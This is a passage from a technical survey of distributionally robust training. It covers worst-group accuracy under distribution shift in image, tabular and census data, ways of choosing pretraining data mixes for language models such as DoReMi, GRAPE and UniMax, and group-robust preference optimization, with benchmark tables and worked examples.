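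All of these methods, with or without group labels, treat the rare examples in the data as a fair sample of the rare group. Jo and colleagues tested what happens when the sample is not fair. They used CelebA, with blond men who wore glasses only in the test data, and coloured handwritten digits. The digit task is to tell 0–4 from 5–9, with colour as the misleading feature, and the images of one rare group were rotated by 90 degrees in the test data. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

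| Method | CelebA, original | CelebA, shifted | Digits, original | Digits, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 89.3 | 59.8 | 73.1 | 65.9 |
| Last layer refitted on training data | 80.7 | 50.3 | 59.8 | 28.0 |
| Progressive data expansion | 91.0 | 56.3 | 72.6 | 65.3 |
| Group DRO with a Wasserstein ball around each group | 90.4 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 71.8 |

Progressive data expansion starts training on a small balanced set and adds the rest of the data in stages. It had the highest accuracy on the original CelebA but lost 34.7 points when the blond men wore glasses, though its accuracy on the shifted data varied by about 11 points between runs. Refitting did worst on both shifted datasets. Giving more weight to the 1,387 blond men, or balancing the data around them, does not add kinds of blond men that are missing from the data.

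A milder shift did much less harm. Jo and colleagues changed Waterbirds so that the waterbirds on land were all waterfowl in training and all seabirds in testing. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was then 91.7%, compared with 94.1% on the original split with corrected labels.

The Wasserstein balls gave the best worst-group accuracy on all three shifted datasets but lowered average accuracy on the shifted CelebA by about a point. Jo and colleagues designed these shifts themselves and placed every one in a rare group, where their method uses its largest radius. Even so, the glasses lowered its accuracy by 18 points.

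## 2020 to 2026: tests on naturally occurring shifts

Jo and colleagues designed the shifts in their tests, as Sagawa and colleagues had done with Waterbirds. Other researchers have used naturally occurring shifts. They train a model on scans from some hospitals and test it on scans from another, or train it on one state's census records and test it on another state's. They choose which hospitals or states to compare, but not how the data differ.

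### Images and text

Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz released DomainBed in 2020. It collects seven image datasets, each divided into domains, such as photographs, paintings and sketches of the same kinds of object, or pictures from wildlife cameras at different sites. Two of the seven are handwritten digits with artificial colours or rotations. Each model is trained on all the domains but one and tested on the one left out. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave every method the same network and the same amount of tuning. No method, including Group DRO with the training domains as its groups, beat ERM by more than one point on average.

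Group DRO's ambiguity set contains only mixtures of the training domains, so its guarantee does not cover a domain left out of training, such as sketches when the model is trained on photographs and paintings.

WILDS, which Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues released later that year, includes tests of both situations. One of its datasets tests tumour detection in tissue scans from a hospital that contributed no training data. ERM was about 93% accurate on the training hospitals and 70% on the new one, where Group DRO reached 68%. In CivilComments, by contrast, every group appears in the training data, and Group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group from 56% to 70%.

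### Tables of records

Most of the later evidence comes from tabular data, such as loan applications or patient files. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) assembled 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from finance, education, public policy, healthcare and civic participation, each with a shift between the training and test data. It compared 19 types of model, including robust training methods. Models that were more accurate before the shift were generally more accurate after it, and the relationship was close to linear (0.81, where 1 is a perfect fit). This suggests that the model with the highest accuracy before a shift is a good starting point for a user who wants accuracy after it.

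*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found the same relationship in nine tabular foundation models. These are large networks, pretrained on many tables, that take a labelled table as input and predict the labels of new rows. The best of the nine needed more memory and computing power than standard deployments offer.

Namkoong's talk *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, from about 2024, reports that accuracy before the shift was correlated with accuracy after it only where covariate shift dominated. Under covariate shift, the right prediction for a given person stays the same, so a model that has learned it better has an advantage both before and after the shift. Under conditional shift, the right prediction can change, so a model can lose accuracy because it learned the old relationship so well.

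Namkoong also argues that the existing tabular benchmarks consisted mainly of covariate shifts. One can check this by dividing the deployed model's loss in the new place by the loss of the best model trained there. If the ratio is close to 1, the deployed model is still about as good as any, so a robust method has little room to improve on it.

### Splitting a drop in accuracy

To tell the two kinds of shift apart, one has to compare similar people in both places. Some people have no counterpart in the other place, which makes the comparison awkward. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, restrict it to a shared distribution $S$, which favours inputs that are common in both the training population $P$ and the target population $Q$:

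$$s(x)\;\propto\;\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}.$$

Let $R_P(x)$ be the model's average loss on people with inputs $x$ in the training population, and $R_Q(x)$ the same in the target. The change in average loss is then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]=\big(\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]\big)+\big(\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]\big)+\big(\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]\big).$$

The middle bracket measures conditional shift, because only the way outcomes depend on inputs changes within it. The outer brackets measure covariate shift, because only the inputs change.

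Suppose the training population is 80% young and 20% old, and the target population is the reverse. The model errs on 10% of the young and 20% of the old in the training population, and on 15% and 30% in the target population, so its overall error rises from 12% to 27%. The shared distribution is half young and half old. Moving from the training age mix to the shared one, with the training error rates, raises the error from 12% to 15%, or 3 points. Switching to the target error rates raises it to 22.5%, so conditional shift adds 7.5 points. Moving to the target age mix adds the remaining 4.5 points.

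Real records have too many columns to tabulate $p$ and $q$, so Cai and colleagues train a classifier to tell training records from target records. A training record's weight in $S$ is proportional to the classifier's probability that it came from the target, and a target record's weight is proportional to the probability that it came from training. Records that the classifier confidently assigns to the correct source therefore get little weight.

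The split helps in choosing a remedy. Cai and colleagues predicted employment from census data in which people of 25 or under were overrepresented. Much of the loss was in the left bracket, because the shared population is harder to predict than the training population, and reweighting the existing data can help with that. When the training data contained nobody over 25, the loss moved to the right bracket. Reweighting cannot help there, and the remedy is to label some older people. A model trained in West Virginia without information on education lost accuracy in Maryland through conditional shift, which calls for better variables or new outcome data.

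The income classifier trained in California lost 10.3 points of accuracy in Puerto Rico. Adding English proficiency to the data cut the loss to 2.1 points, with no change to the training objective. Namkoong describes how the team found the missing variable. They fitted a model of income in each place, then fitted a small decision tree to the difference between the two models on the shared distribution. The tree isolated occupations that require language skills.

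### A test with 90,000 configurations

Liu, Wang and colleagues kept extending the census study. The August 2025 version, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, tests 45 methods, in a total of 90,000 configurations, on 172 pairs of training and target distributions from eight tabular datasets with natural shifts. Conditional shift was the most common type, although machine learning research has concentrated on covariate shift. The robust methods performed very differently depending on the type of shift, and overall they were no better than ordinary training.

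In an earlier count, Namkoong reports that 80% of the 169 pairs with a significant loss of accuracy lost it mainly through conditional shift. The count excludes pairs where the model transferred well, so the 80% applies to failures, not to shifts in general.

To find out why DRO did not help, the team trained 10,000 DRO models and regressed their accuracy in the target state on model class, divergence, radius and validation method, controlling for differences between tasks and states. Model class mattered most, and tree ensembles, which add up many small decision trees, did far better than the others. The effect of the ambiguity set was inconsistent. A set that helped predict income might not help predict which low-income people have public health insurance. Scoring each model by its worst state did not make DRO reliable either.

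Liu and colleagues conclude that the model class and the tuning affect performance more than the ambiguity set or its radius. Many DRO papers compare a robust linear model or neural network with the same model trained without DRO, which is the right way to isolate the effect of the objective. For practitioners with tabular data, however, the relevant alternative is a well-tuned tree ensemble, which usually outperforms the robust model.

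### Why a general set misses a particular shift

Training against a divergence ball doesn't help even when the ball is large enough to contain most real shifts. A small example shows how this happens.

Suppose a fifth of workers in each of two places have jobs that need English. In the first place, 60% of them earn a high income, compared with 20% of other workers. The best rule there predicts a high income for workers in English-language jobs and a low one for everyone else, and it is wrong for 24% of workers. In the second place, only 20% of workers in English-language jobs earn a high income, and nothing else differs. The same rule is wrong for 32% of workers there, while predicting a low income for everyone would be wrong for 20%.

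The new place is at a chi-square divergence of 0.067 from home, so a ball of that radius contains it. For a rule with an ordinary error rate of $p$, the worst-case error rate over the ball is

$$p+\sqrt{2r\,p(1-p)},$$

which is 39.6% for the home rule. The low-for-everyone rule errs on 28% at home and has a worst case of 44.4%. DRO therefore keeps the home rule, as ERM does, in line with Hu and colleagues' theorem. The guarantee is valid, since 32% is less than 39.6%, but the decision is 12 points worse than it could have been.

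The worst-case distribution raises the weight of every error by the same factor. This lowers the share of high earners from 60% to 42% in the English-language jobs and raises it from 20% to 34% in the other jobs. The actual shift was much larger but affected only one fifth of the population. Because the ball allows changes everywhere at once, its worst case mostly makes outcomes less predictable, and a rule cannot do much about that.

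If only the share of high earners in English-language jobs can vary, from 20% to 60%, the home rule's worst-case error is 32% and the low-for-everyone rule's is 28%, so DRO chooses the latter. This raises error by 4 points at home and lowers it by 12 in the new place, but the user had to know which jobs to single out.

In the census data, too, Namkoong found that the worst-case distributions did not resemble the real states. When the team trained tree ensembles on the worst-case distribution from KL-DRO, accuracy improved in the worst of the 50 states but dropped a lot across the states.

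DRO methods that allowed shifts only in selected variables gave very different results depending on which variables the researchers selected. In the health-insurance task, the relationship that changed most between Nebraska and Louisiana was the one between income and coverage. Knowing to select income requires data from Louisiana, and anyone who has those data can also train on them.

### The case for preparing anyway

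*Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts*, a commentary that starts from a company's attempt to predict which customers will leave, points out that data from the time of use are often unavailable while the model is being developed. Developers must then either ignore the shift or guess its form. Despite the criticism, Namkoong considers DRO useful when a simple description fits the real shift, as with performance across demographic groups.

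Two recent methods divide the data into groups. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* adds a Wasserstein penalty within each group, much as Jo and colleagues put a ball around each group. On its census test, worst-group accuracy was 61%, compared with 56% for Group DRO, and average accuracy over the groups was 71.5%, compared with 69.5%. The worst-group lead is about as large as the typical variation between runs, which is 6 points for the new method. The lead was wider in a series of tests where the share of better-educated people ranged from 10% to 90%, with worst-group accuracy of 60% to 63% for the new method and 40% to 45% for Group DRO. This shift is artificial, because the training data had equal numbers of people at each education level, and the series shows each method at its best setting.

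Kim, Jo and Chae's *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, from October 2026, has a broader comparison. It uses five datasets: census incomes, a Portuguese bank's marketing calls, credit-card defaults in Taiwan, online shopping sessions and taxi rides in Mexico City. Each model is trained and scored on records from the same source. For scoring, the records are split into four groups by an attribute, such as sex, and the outcome. "Mean" is the average accuracy of the four groups, weighted equally, and "worst" is the lowest of the four. Both are then averaged over several attributes. The natural shifts are three transfers of an income classifier, from Arizona to Massachusetts, Massachusetts to Michigan and Michigan to Arizona. The table gives accuracy in percent.

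| Method | Five datasets, mean | Five datasets, worst | State transfers, mean | State transfers, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, ERM | 72.1 | 44.7 | 77.2 | 62.6 |
| XGBoost (tree ensemble) | 72.9 | 46.0 | 78.2 | 64.3 |
| Chi-square DRO | 70.0 | 47.8 | 73.4 | 60.9 |
| KL-DRO | 69.0 | 43.2 | 74.8 | 61.2 |
| TabPFN (foundation model) | 73.8 | 47.9 | 78.2 | 64.2 |
| TabPFN, DRO over estimated groups | 79.3 | 72.6 | 78.5 | 68.3 |
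| TabPFN, DRO over several sources | 79.1 | 69.3 | 79.2 | 71.9 |
| Group DRO, true group labels | 76.5 | 71.8 | 79.0 | 76.0 |

On the five datasets, chi-square DRO did 1.8 points better than XGBoost on the worst group and 2.9 points worse on the mean. The worst-group gain is smaller than the variation between chi-square DRO's runs, which averaged 2.4 points. KL-DRO did worse than XGBoost on both measures. On the state transfers, both DRO methods did worse than XGBoost and the plain neural network on both measures. Kim and colleagues took the chi-square and KL figures from a 2025 study whose set-up they followed, so small differences between these figures and the others may not mean much.

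The adapted foundation models did far better. TabPFN predicts a new row's class using attention over the labelled rows in its input, and the probability of each class is the total attention on rows with that label. In a simulation where two rare groups each made up 5% of the labelled rows, only 23% of a typical rare-group row's attention went to its own group. Kim and colleagues cluster the rows within each class, treat the clusters as groups, and apply Group DRO to an 8,320-parameter component that adjusts the attention (0.016% of the model's parameters). Adaptation raised the share of attention within the group from 23% to 56% and took about 24 seconds per dataset, compared with 214 for ordinary fine-tuning.

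They then kept the same component and replaced the groups with a chi-square ball over individual rows. Every ball size did worse than ordinary training. Worst-group accuracy on the five datasets was 47.3% with ordinary training, 47.2% with the smallest ball and 37.1% with the largest, against 72.6% with the estimated groups. With the model held fixed, the choice of ambiguity set therefore made a difference of about 25 points. This limits Liu and colleagues' conclusion, because the set may matter little among general-purpose balls but a great deal once it contains the right groups. However, the scoring favours the grouped version, because both its clusters and the groups it is scored on depend on the outcome.

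The version with several sources lets the relationship between inputs and outcomes vary. It divides the labelled rows into up to ten clusters, obtains TabPFN's predictions from each cluster alone, and guards against every mixture of those predictions. The conditional shifts in its set therefore come from differences already present in the data. Without true group labels, it had the best averages on the transfers between states. From Massachusetts to Michigan, however, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 71.9% to 70.5%, and the version with estimated groups lowered it to 66.4%. The estimated-group version reached 76.4% when given the true groups instead, so Kim and colleagues suspect that the clusters did not match the groups that mattered in Michigan.

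Kim and colleagues also report a method for users who have group labels, which involves no robust training. It gives another foundation model, TabICL, a group-balanced selection of labelled rows. Its worst-group accuracy was 72.0% on the five datasets and 76.2% on the state transfers, level with Group DRO on both, and its mean accuracy was higher.

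## 2019 to 2026: choosing the data mix for language models

Developers who pretrain a language model usually know which groups their data falls into, because they know its sources, such as web pages, computer code, books and encyclopedias. But they must decide how much of each to use before they know everything people will do with the model. Many set the proportions by judgement, as was done for the Pile, a public collection of text from 22 sources, or domains. Others try different mixes and keep the one that does best on a list of test tasks, but this takes a lot of compute, and the chosen mix may suit only those tasks. DRO doesn't need a list of test tasks, and its aim is a model that does well on whichever mixture of the domains turns out to matter.

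### Difficult text and badly learned text

Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) showed in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* that extra training text can make a language model worse. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. A model trained only on Yelp reviews had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews, but this rose to 43 when news made up 90% of the training text.

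Applying CVaR to single sentences made performance much worse, with a perplexity above 80, because the hardest sentences can be broken fragments unlike anything in real use. Oren and colleagues therefore sorted the sentences into ten topics with a standard clustering method. The worst case could change only each topic's share of the data, and no share could grow by more than a set factor.

Raw loss was still a poor guide to which topic needed attention because some groups are inherently harder to predict, a point Konti and colleagues later made with hospital patients. Suppose the best possible model has a perplexity of 60 on news and 32 on reviews, and the current model has 62 and 43. The current model's losses are the logarithms of its perplexities, 4.13 on news and 3.76 on reviews. The worst-case objective then puts its weight on news, where the model has almost nothing left to learn.

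The remedy is the same too, subtracting the best achievable loss. If $p_z$ is the true distribution of text in topic $z$ and $p_\theta$ is the model, the excess loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_z}\big[\log p_z(x)-\log p_\theta(x)\big]=\mathrm{KL}(p_z\,\|\,p_\theta).$$

In the example, the excess loss is 0.03 on news and 0.30 on reviews, so the weight moves to reviews. Because $p_z$ is unknown, Oren and colleagues instead subtracted the loss of a bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before, fitted to each topic. This crude baseline can work because only differences between topics matter. If it overstates the best achievable loss by the same amount for every topic, the same topic still has the largest excess.

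With 90% news in the training text, this method lowered perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points compared with ordinary training, undoing about half of the increase caused by the news. It also lowered perplexity by 4 points on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which were not in the training data. Without the baseline, training concentrated almost entirely on news. When the training text contained no news, perplexity under the most cautious setting was about 2 points higher than with ordinary training.

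### DoReMi, step by step

Oren and colleagues wanted a robust model. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, kept the robust objective but threw the robust model away and used only the domain weights it produced. Their procedure has three stages:

1. Train a small reference model in the ordinary way on some starting mix, such as the Pile's default proportions. Its loss on a domain indicates how hard that domain is.
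2. Train a second small model, the proxy, with the Group DRO algorithm, using excess loss over the reference model in place of raw loss. Record the domain weights at every step and average them.
3. Draw a new training set in which each domain's share equals its average weight, and train the large model on it in the ordinary way.

If $L_i(\theta)$ is the proxy's average loss per token on domain $i$ (a token is a word or part of a word) and $L_i^{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's, the second stage solves

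$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\alpha}\;\sum_i\alpha_i\big[L_i(\theta)-L_i^{\text{ref}}\big],$$

where the weights $\alpha_i$ are non-negative and sum to one.

Suppose there are three domains, each with a weight of 1/3:

| Domain | Proxy's loss | Reference loss | Excess | Multiplier | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 3.6 | 3.1 | 0.5 | 1.649 | 0.415 |
| Code | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.105 | 0.278 |
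| Books | 3.9 | 3.7 | 0.2 | 1.221 | 0.307 |

This is the Group DRO update with a step size of 1. Xie and colleagues then mix in 0.1% of the uniform distribution, which changes these weights by less than 0.0001 but keeps every domain's weight above zero. The proxy takes its gradient step with web text weighted about 1.5 times as heavily as code. If the update had used raw losses, the weight on books would have risen to 0.55 and the weight on code would have dropped to 0.04 in a single step, because code is easier to predict.

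Xie and colleagues depart from the formula by setting the excess loss to zero on every token where the proxy has a lower loss than the reference, because the Group DRO update needs non-negative losses. A domain where the proxy is better on half the tokens and worse on the other half therefore still has a positive excess loss.

### Gains in accuracy and speed

Xie and colleagues used reference and proxy models with 280 million parameters to choose the data mix for a model with 8 billion. Training the two small models took 8% of the computation needed to train the large one. On five tasks, mostly question answering, the large model's average accuracy rose from 20.0% with the Pile's default mix to 26.6% with the new one. With the new mix, the model needed 75,000 training steps to match the accuracy it reached after 200,000 steps with the default mix.

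In the new mix, general web pages rose from 11% to 61% of the text, while papers from arXiv, a repository of scientific preprints, fell from 10.5% to 0.4%. The large model's loss still fell on all 22 domains, including arXiv.

Xie and colleagues suggest that a model needs few examples of very predictable text, and few of very unpredictable text because an untrained model already guesses all words about equally. They illustrate this with a vocabulary of three words. One domain always uses the same word, another uses all three equally often, and a third lies in between. DoReMi gave these domains weights of 0.39, 0 and 0.61, and the resulting model did better on every domain than one trained on an equal mix. Giving no weight to the unpredictable domain did no harm because the model's initial predictions there were already correct.

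Both parts of the excess loss matter. In tests with 280-million-parameter models, choosing the mix by the proxy's loss alone, which favours hard domains, raised the loss on every domain compared with the default mix. Choosing it by the reference model's loss alone, which favours easy domains, did the same.

### The robust objective only picks the mix

The final model minimizes average loss on a fixed data mix. For neural networks, this need not produce the robust model, so there is no guarantee on the final model's performance on its worst domain.

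At 1 billion parameters, the proxy trained with Group DRO had a higher loss on all 22 domains than a model of the same size trained on the default mix. A third model of that size, trained in the ordinary way on data mixed according to the proxy's weights, had a lower loss than the default model on 19 of the domains. Xie and colleagues think the proxy did worse because its training multiplied the losses by the weights, whereas the third model was trained on more text from the domains given more weight.

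The choice of proxy affected the result considerably. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter model's results with mixes from proxies of four sizes.

| Source of the mix | Average accuracy (%) | Loss on worst domain |
|---|---|---|
| Default proportions | 20.0 | 1.71 |
| 70-million-parameter proxy | 21.1 | 1.63 |
| 150-million-parameter proxy | 22.5 | 1.56 |
| 280-million-parameter proxy | 26.6 | 1.46 |
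| 1-billion-parameter proxy | 22.4 | 1.58 |

The 6.5-point gain came from the best of the four proxies. The other three gave gains of 1.1 to 2.5 points, including the largest, which most resembles the final model. The largest proxy also produced a different mix than the best one did, with 12% general web pages instead of 61%, 33% from a second web collection instead of 10%, and 15% medical abstracts instead of 1%. Xie and colleagues take this as a sign that the weights may have several local optima.

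DoReMi's results also depend on the data mix used to train its reference model. On Google's GLaM dataset, a first round with a reference model trained on an equal mix gave about the same accuracy as the equal mix itself. A second round, with a reference model trained on the mix from the first, did about as well as a mix that Google had tuned on downstream tasks.

### Adjusting the mix during training

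Sheared LLaMA, which Mengzhou Xia and colleagues released in 2023, applies a similar update to the final model, so it needs no proxy and no domain weights have to transfer between model sizes. They pruned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model to a much smaller one and continued to train it. At regular intervals they measured its loss on each domain and compared it with an estimate of the loss a model of that size should reach. They multiplied each domain's share by the exponential of any excess over that estimate, then drew the next batches in the new proportions. This method, which they call dynamic batch loading, depends on good estimates of the target losses.

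Fan, Glarou and Jaggi (2025), in *GRAPE*, moved the worst case from the training domains to the tasks that the developer wants the model to do. The method keeps two sets of weights, one for the domains and one for the tasks. Progress on task $n$ is the relative fall in its loss over one training step,

$$r_n=\frac{\ell_n(\theta_t)-\ell_n(\theta_{t+1})}{\ell_n(\theta_t)},$$

and the domain weights maximize the smallest expected $r_n$. If one task's loss falls from 2.0 to 1.9 and another's from 4.0 to 3.9, the progress is 5% and 2.5%, so the second task gains weight.

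Computing this for every possible mix would be impractical, so Fan and colleagues estimate it from gradients. The inner product of a domain's gradient and a task's gradient, divided by the task's loss, approximates how much a small step on that domain's text would help the task. Domains that help the lagging tasks gain weight. Fan and colleagues update the domain and task weights every 100 steps, which adds about 15% to the gradient computation with seven domains and six tasks.

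The experiments used a corpus sorted into 20 topics, with six reasoning benchmarks as the tasks. The table gives average accuracy in percent. DoGE, an earlier method from the same group, also uses gradients to choose the data mix but gives all the tasks equal weight, so the comparison with it shows the effect of optimizing for the worst case.

| Method | 125 million parameters | 0.7 billion parameters |
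|---|---|---|
| Equal mix | 40.9 | 48.1 |
| DoGE | 42.5 | 48.7 |
| GRAPE | 44.2 | 49.6 |

Optimizing for the worst case over tasks added 1.7 points to the smaller model's score and 0.8 to the larger one's. With GRAPE, the larger model matched the equal mix using about 40% fewer tokens. It beat the equal mix on all six tasks, though by only a hundredth of a point on one, while DoGE beat the equal mix on three. Fan and colleagues also trained on six widely used languages with eight others as targets, and GRAPE had a lower loss than DoGE or an equal mix on all eight.

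GRAPE and DoReMi address different problems, and Fan and colleagues do not compare them. GRAPE protects against neglect of any task on a list, using validation examples from those tasks during training. A developer who doesn't yet know how the model will be used has no such list.

### DoReMi as a baseline

Xie and colleagues compared their mix on the Pile with one set of default proportions, which devoted more than a fifth of the text to arXiv and biomedical papers. Part of the gain may come from how poorly those proportions suited question answering. Later researchers used other corpora and compared against stronger baselines.

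Held, Paranjape and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison, in *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility*. They reran nine existing mixes with the same code, tokenizer and corpus, the 2.1-trillion-token Dolma. They trained models of 0.55 to 4.1 billion parameters and scored them on coding, mathematics, translation, reasoning and general knowledge. In one setting, the corpus had far more text than the models needed for training. In the other, they shrank the corpus so that models had to repeat some of it, as large training runs often do.

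UniMax, the simple method that did best, makes the sources' shares as equal as possible without repeating any source more than a set number of times. Suppose three sources hold 100, 10 and 1 billion tokens, the model will train on 30 billion, and no source may be repeated. UniMax takes all of the two small sources and 19 billion tokens from the large one. Computing the shares is trivial and involves no training.

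The table shows each mix's average rank across the tasks for the largest models, out of 15 methods including Held and colleagues' own. Lower is better. The three versions of DoReMi differ in the mix used to train the reference model.

| Mix | Ample text | Repeated text |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 6.5 | 10.5 |
| Proportional to size | 10.4 | 5.6 |
| Dolma's hand-set mix | 9.5 | 5.4 |
| DoReMi from equal shares | 10.3 | 15.0 |
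| DoReMi from proportional | 13.7 | 10.2 |
| DoReMi from the hand-set mix | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| UniMax | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| UtiliMax with language-model ratings | 3.4 | 2.9 |

In all six cases, DoReMi's mix ranked worse than the mix it started from. With ample text, the version that started from equal shares had the lowest loss of any method on translation, but its loss on mathematics was 1.39, against 1.21 for the hand-set mix. DoReMi also ignores how much text each source holds. A 1.6-trillion-token run that drew 30% of its tokens from a source with 133 billion would go through that source 3.6 times.

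UtiliMax, Held and colleagues' method, starts from UniMax and shifts weight towards sources that seem useful for the target tasks. They estimated usefulness by training a small model on each source or, with about 200 times less compute, by having an existing language model rate 256 documents from each. The optimization comes from portfolio theory and penalizes concentrating on a few sources. Without that penalty, the estimates led to poor mixes in at least one setting. Held and colleagues compare UniMax's success with DeMiguel and colleagues' finding that equally weighted portfolios are hard to beat.

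Diao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLIMB*, reached a kinder verdict on DoReMi. This team at the chipmaker Nvidia clustered web text by topic and trained 112 small models on different mixes in three rounds. After each round they fitted a regression model that predicts accuracy from the mix, and used it to decide which mixes to try next. An earlier method, RegMix, does this in a single round. With 1-billion-parameter models, average accuracy on six reasoning tasks was:

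| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Random mix | 57.9 |
| DoReMi | 59.2 |
| RegMix | 59.4 |
| CLIMB | 60.4 |

Unlike DoReMi's, CLIMB's search used validation questions from three of the six tasks. CLIMB's results changed little with the size of the small models, from 60.1% with 62 million parameters to 60.4% with 350 million.

### What a good mix is good for

A third comparison, in *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models* (Belenki, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), helps explain why these verdicts differ. The method trains one small model on each domain, then estimates how a mix would perform by averaging the models' next-token predictions, weighted by the mix's proportions. This estimate is an input to a regression fitted to 25 small training runs. Belenki and colleagues used the method to pick mixes for several goals and trained 1-billion-parameter models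 on SlimPajama, a corpus with seven domains.

| Mix | Perplexity on the seven domains | Accuracy on ten tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 8.09 | 35.9 |
| Proportional to size | 8.45 | 37.0 |
| DoReMi | 8.16 | 36.4 |
| Belenki and colleagues, for low loss on the domains | 8.04 | 35.2 |
| Belenki and colleagues, for domains and validation tasks | 9.26 | 38.3 |

The mix that predicted the training domains best had the lowest accuracy, and the mix that predicted them worst had the highest. In a separate set of models, the rank correlation between accuracy and average loss on the domains was only 0.28, compared with 0.84 for loss on validation tasks, which were different from the ten in the table. This is a problem for guarding against mixtures of training domains, because protection in the worst mixture of web text, code and papers has limited value if loss on those domains is a poor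 predictor of how well the model answers questions.

The DoReMi figure may depend on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Belenki and colleagues took the weights from another paper, which used a 124-million-parameter proxy to find them, and they note that a different tokenizer might have led to different weights. The tokenizer affects both the shares and the losses. Suppose one tokenizer splits a body of code into 250,000 tokens and another into 400,000, and a model's total loss on the code is 500,000 either way. The loss per token is then 2.0 with the first and 1.25 with the second. An excess loss of 0.2 per token would likewise shrink to 0.125, so the worst-case weights would favour code less. A 20% share of the tokens would also contain less code. Held and colleagues recomputed every learned mix for this reason, which makes theirs the fairer test of DoReMi.

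### Rivals to minimax selection

In their survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) treat DoReMi as an early step and describe its transferability as very poor. The proxy model has to resemble the main model in architecture, training set-up and data, so a developer who adds a domain or changes the architecture has to rerun the procedure.

Methods that predict performance have taken over much of the role of distributionally robust optimization in choosing the data mix. RegMix, CLIMB and Belenki and colleagues' method all learn how performance depends on the mix, then search for the best one. The developer can reuse the same small training runs for a new goal, whereas DoReMi has the worst-case goal built in. Other methods fit formulas that include the amount of training, because the best mix changes with it. According to Chen and colleagues,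 code and mathematics help most when the training budget is small, and varied web text becomes more important as the budget grows. Xie and colleagues had seen a related effect, in which some domains started with very high weights that fell quickly during the first 50,000 steps.

Methods that change the data mix during training differ in which domains they favour. ADO favours those where another example would reduce the loss most. Velocitune favours those furthest behind a target loss, which is closer to the worst-case idea because it tries to keep any domain from falling behind.

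Chen and colleagues expect learned mixes to become dominant, but they report that much research and engineering still starts with simple rules, because these require almost no resources and behave predictably. The largest models in the experiments described here have 8 billion parameters, and most are far smaller. Researchers also have not settled on how to define a domain. Sorting text by topic instead of by source has improved results with the same mixing method and training budget, so the choice of groups matters here, as it did for photographs and census records.

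## 2024 to 2026: robust training on human preferences

After pretraining, developers train a language model to give answers that people prefer. An annotator reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one, and the developer collects many thousands of such choices. In the usual model of these choices, which Bradley and Terry proposed in 1952, each answer has a hidden reward $r$, and a person picks the first answer with probability $1/(1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)})$. If the first answer's reward is higher by 1, the person picks it 73% of the time.

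In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer fits a reward model to the choices. The language model $\pi$ then learns to produce answers with high rewards, at a penalty of $\beta$ per unit of KL divergence from a reference model. The best model under this objective makes each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ more or less likely by an exponential factor, $\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r/\beta}$. One can solve this for the reward, up to a constant that cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses that fact to skip the reward model. For a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$, it defines a margin and a loss:

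$$m=\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right),\qquad \ell=\log\big(1+e^{-m}\big).$$

This is the loss of logistic regression, and ordinary DPO is ERM on the collected pairs.

*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) separates three ways in which the people who later use a model may differ from its annotators: the mix of groups can change, the prompts can change, and people can judge the same pair of answers differently. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists disagreement among annotators, biased annotator selection, and drift over time as causes of such differences.

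### Groups of people

Suppose 80% of the annotators choose the longer of two answers nine times out of ten, and the other 20% choose the shorter one nine times out of ten. Overall, the longer answer is chosen 74% of the time. A single reward model therefore gives it a reward 1.05 higher, and training pushes the language model towards long answers for everyone. The loss is 0.41 for the majority, 1.24 for the minority and 0.57 on average. Group DRO would set the reward gap to zero, so the reward would not depend on length. Both groups would then have a loss of 0.69, which is nearly half the minority's previous loss but higher than the previous average.

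The model can avoid this compromise if its input identifies the group, because it can then learn opposite preferences for the two groups and reach a loss of 0.33 for each. In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) add a description of the group to every prompt and minimize the largest DPO loss among the groups. Their method, GRPO, uses the Group DRO weight updates, with losses scaled up for groups that are sampled less often.

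In simulations with two groups and 300 comparisons, GRPO was tested against fixed weights that give a small group's pairs more influence. The fixed weights came closest to GRPO when the groups differed only in size. When the groups were the same size but had different answers to compare, the fixed weights had no effect, but GRPO still lowered the worst group's loss.

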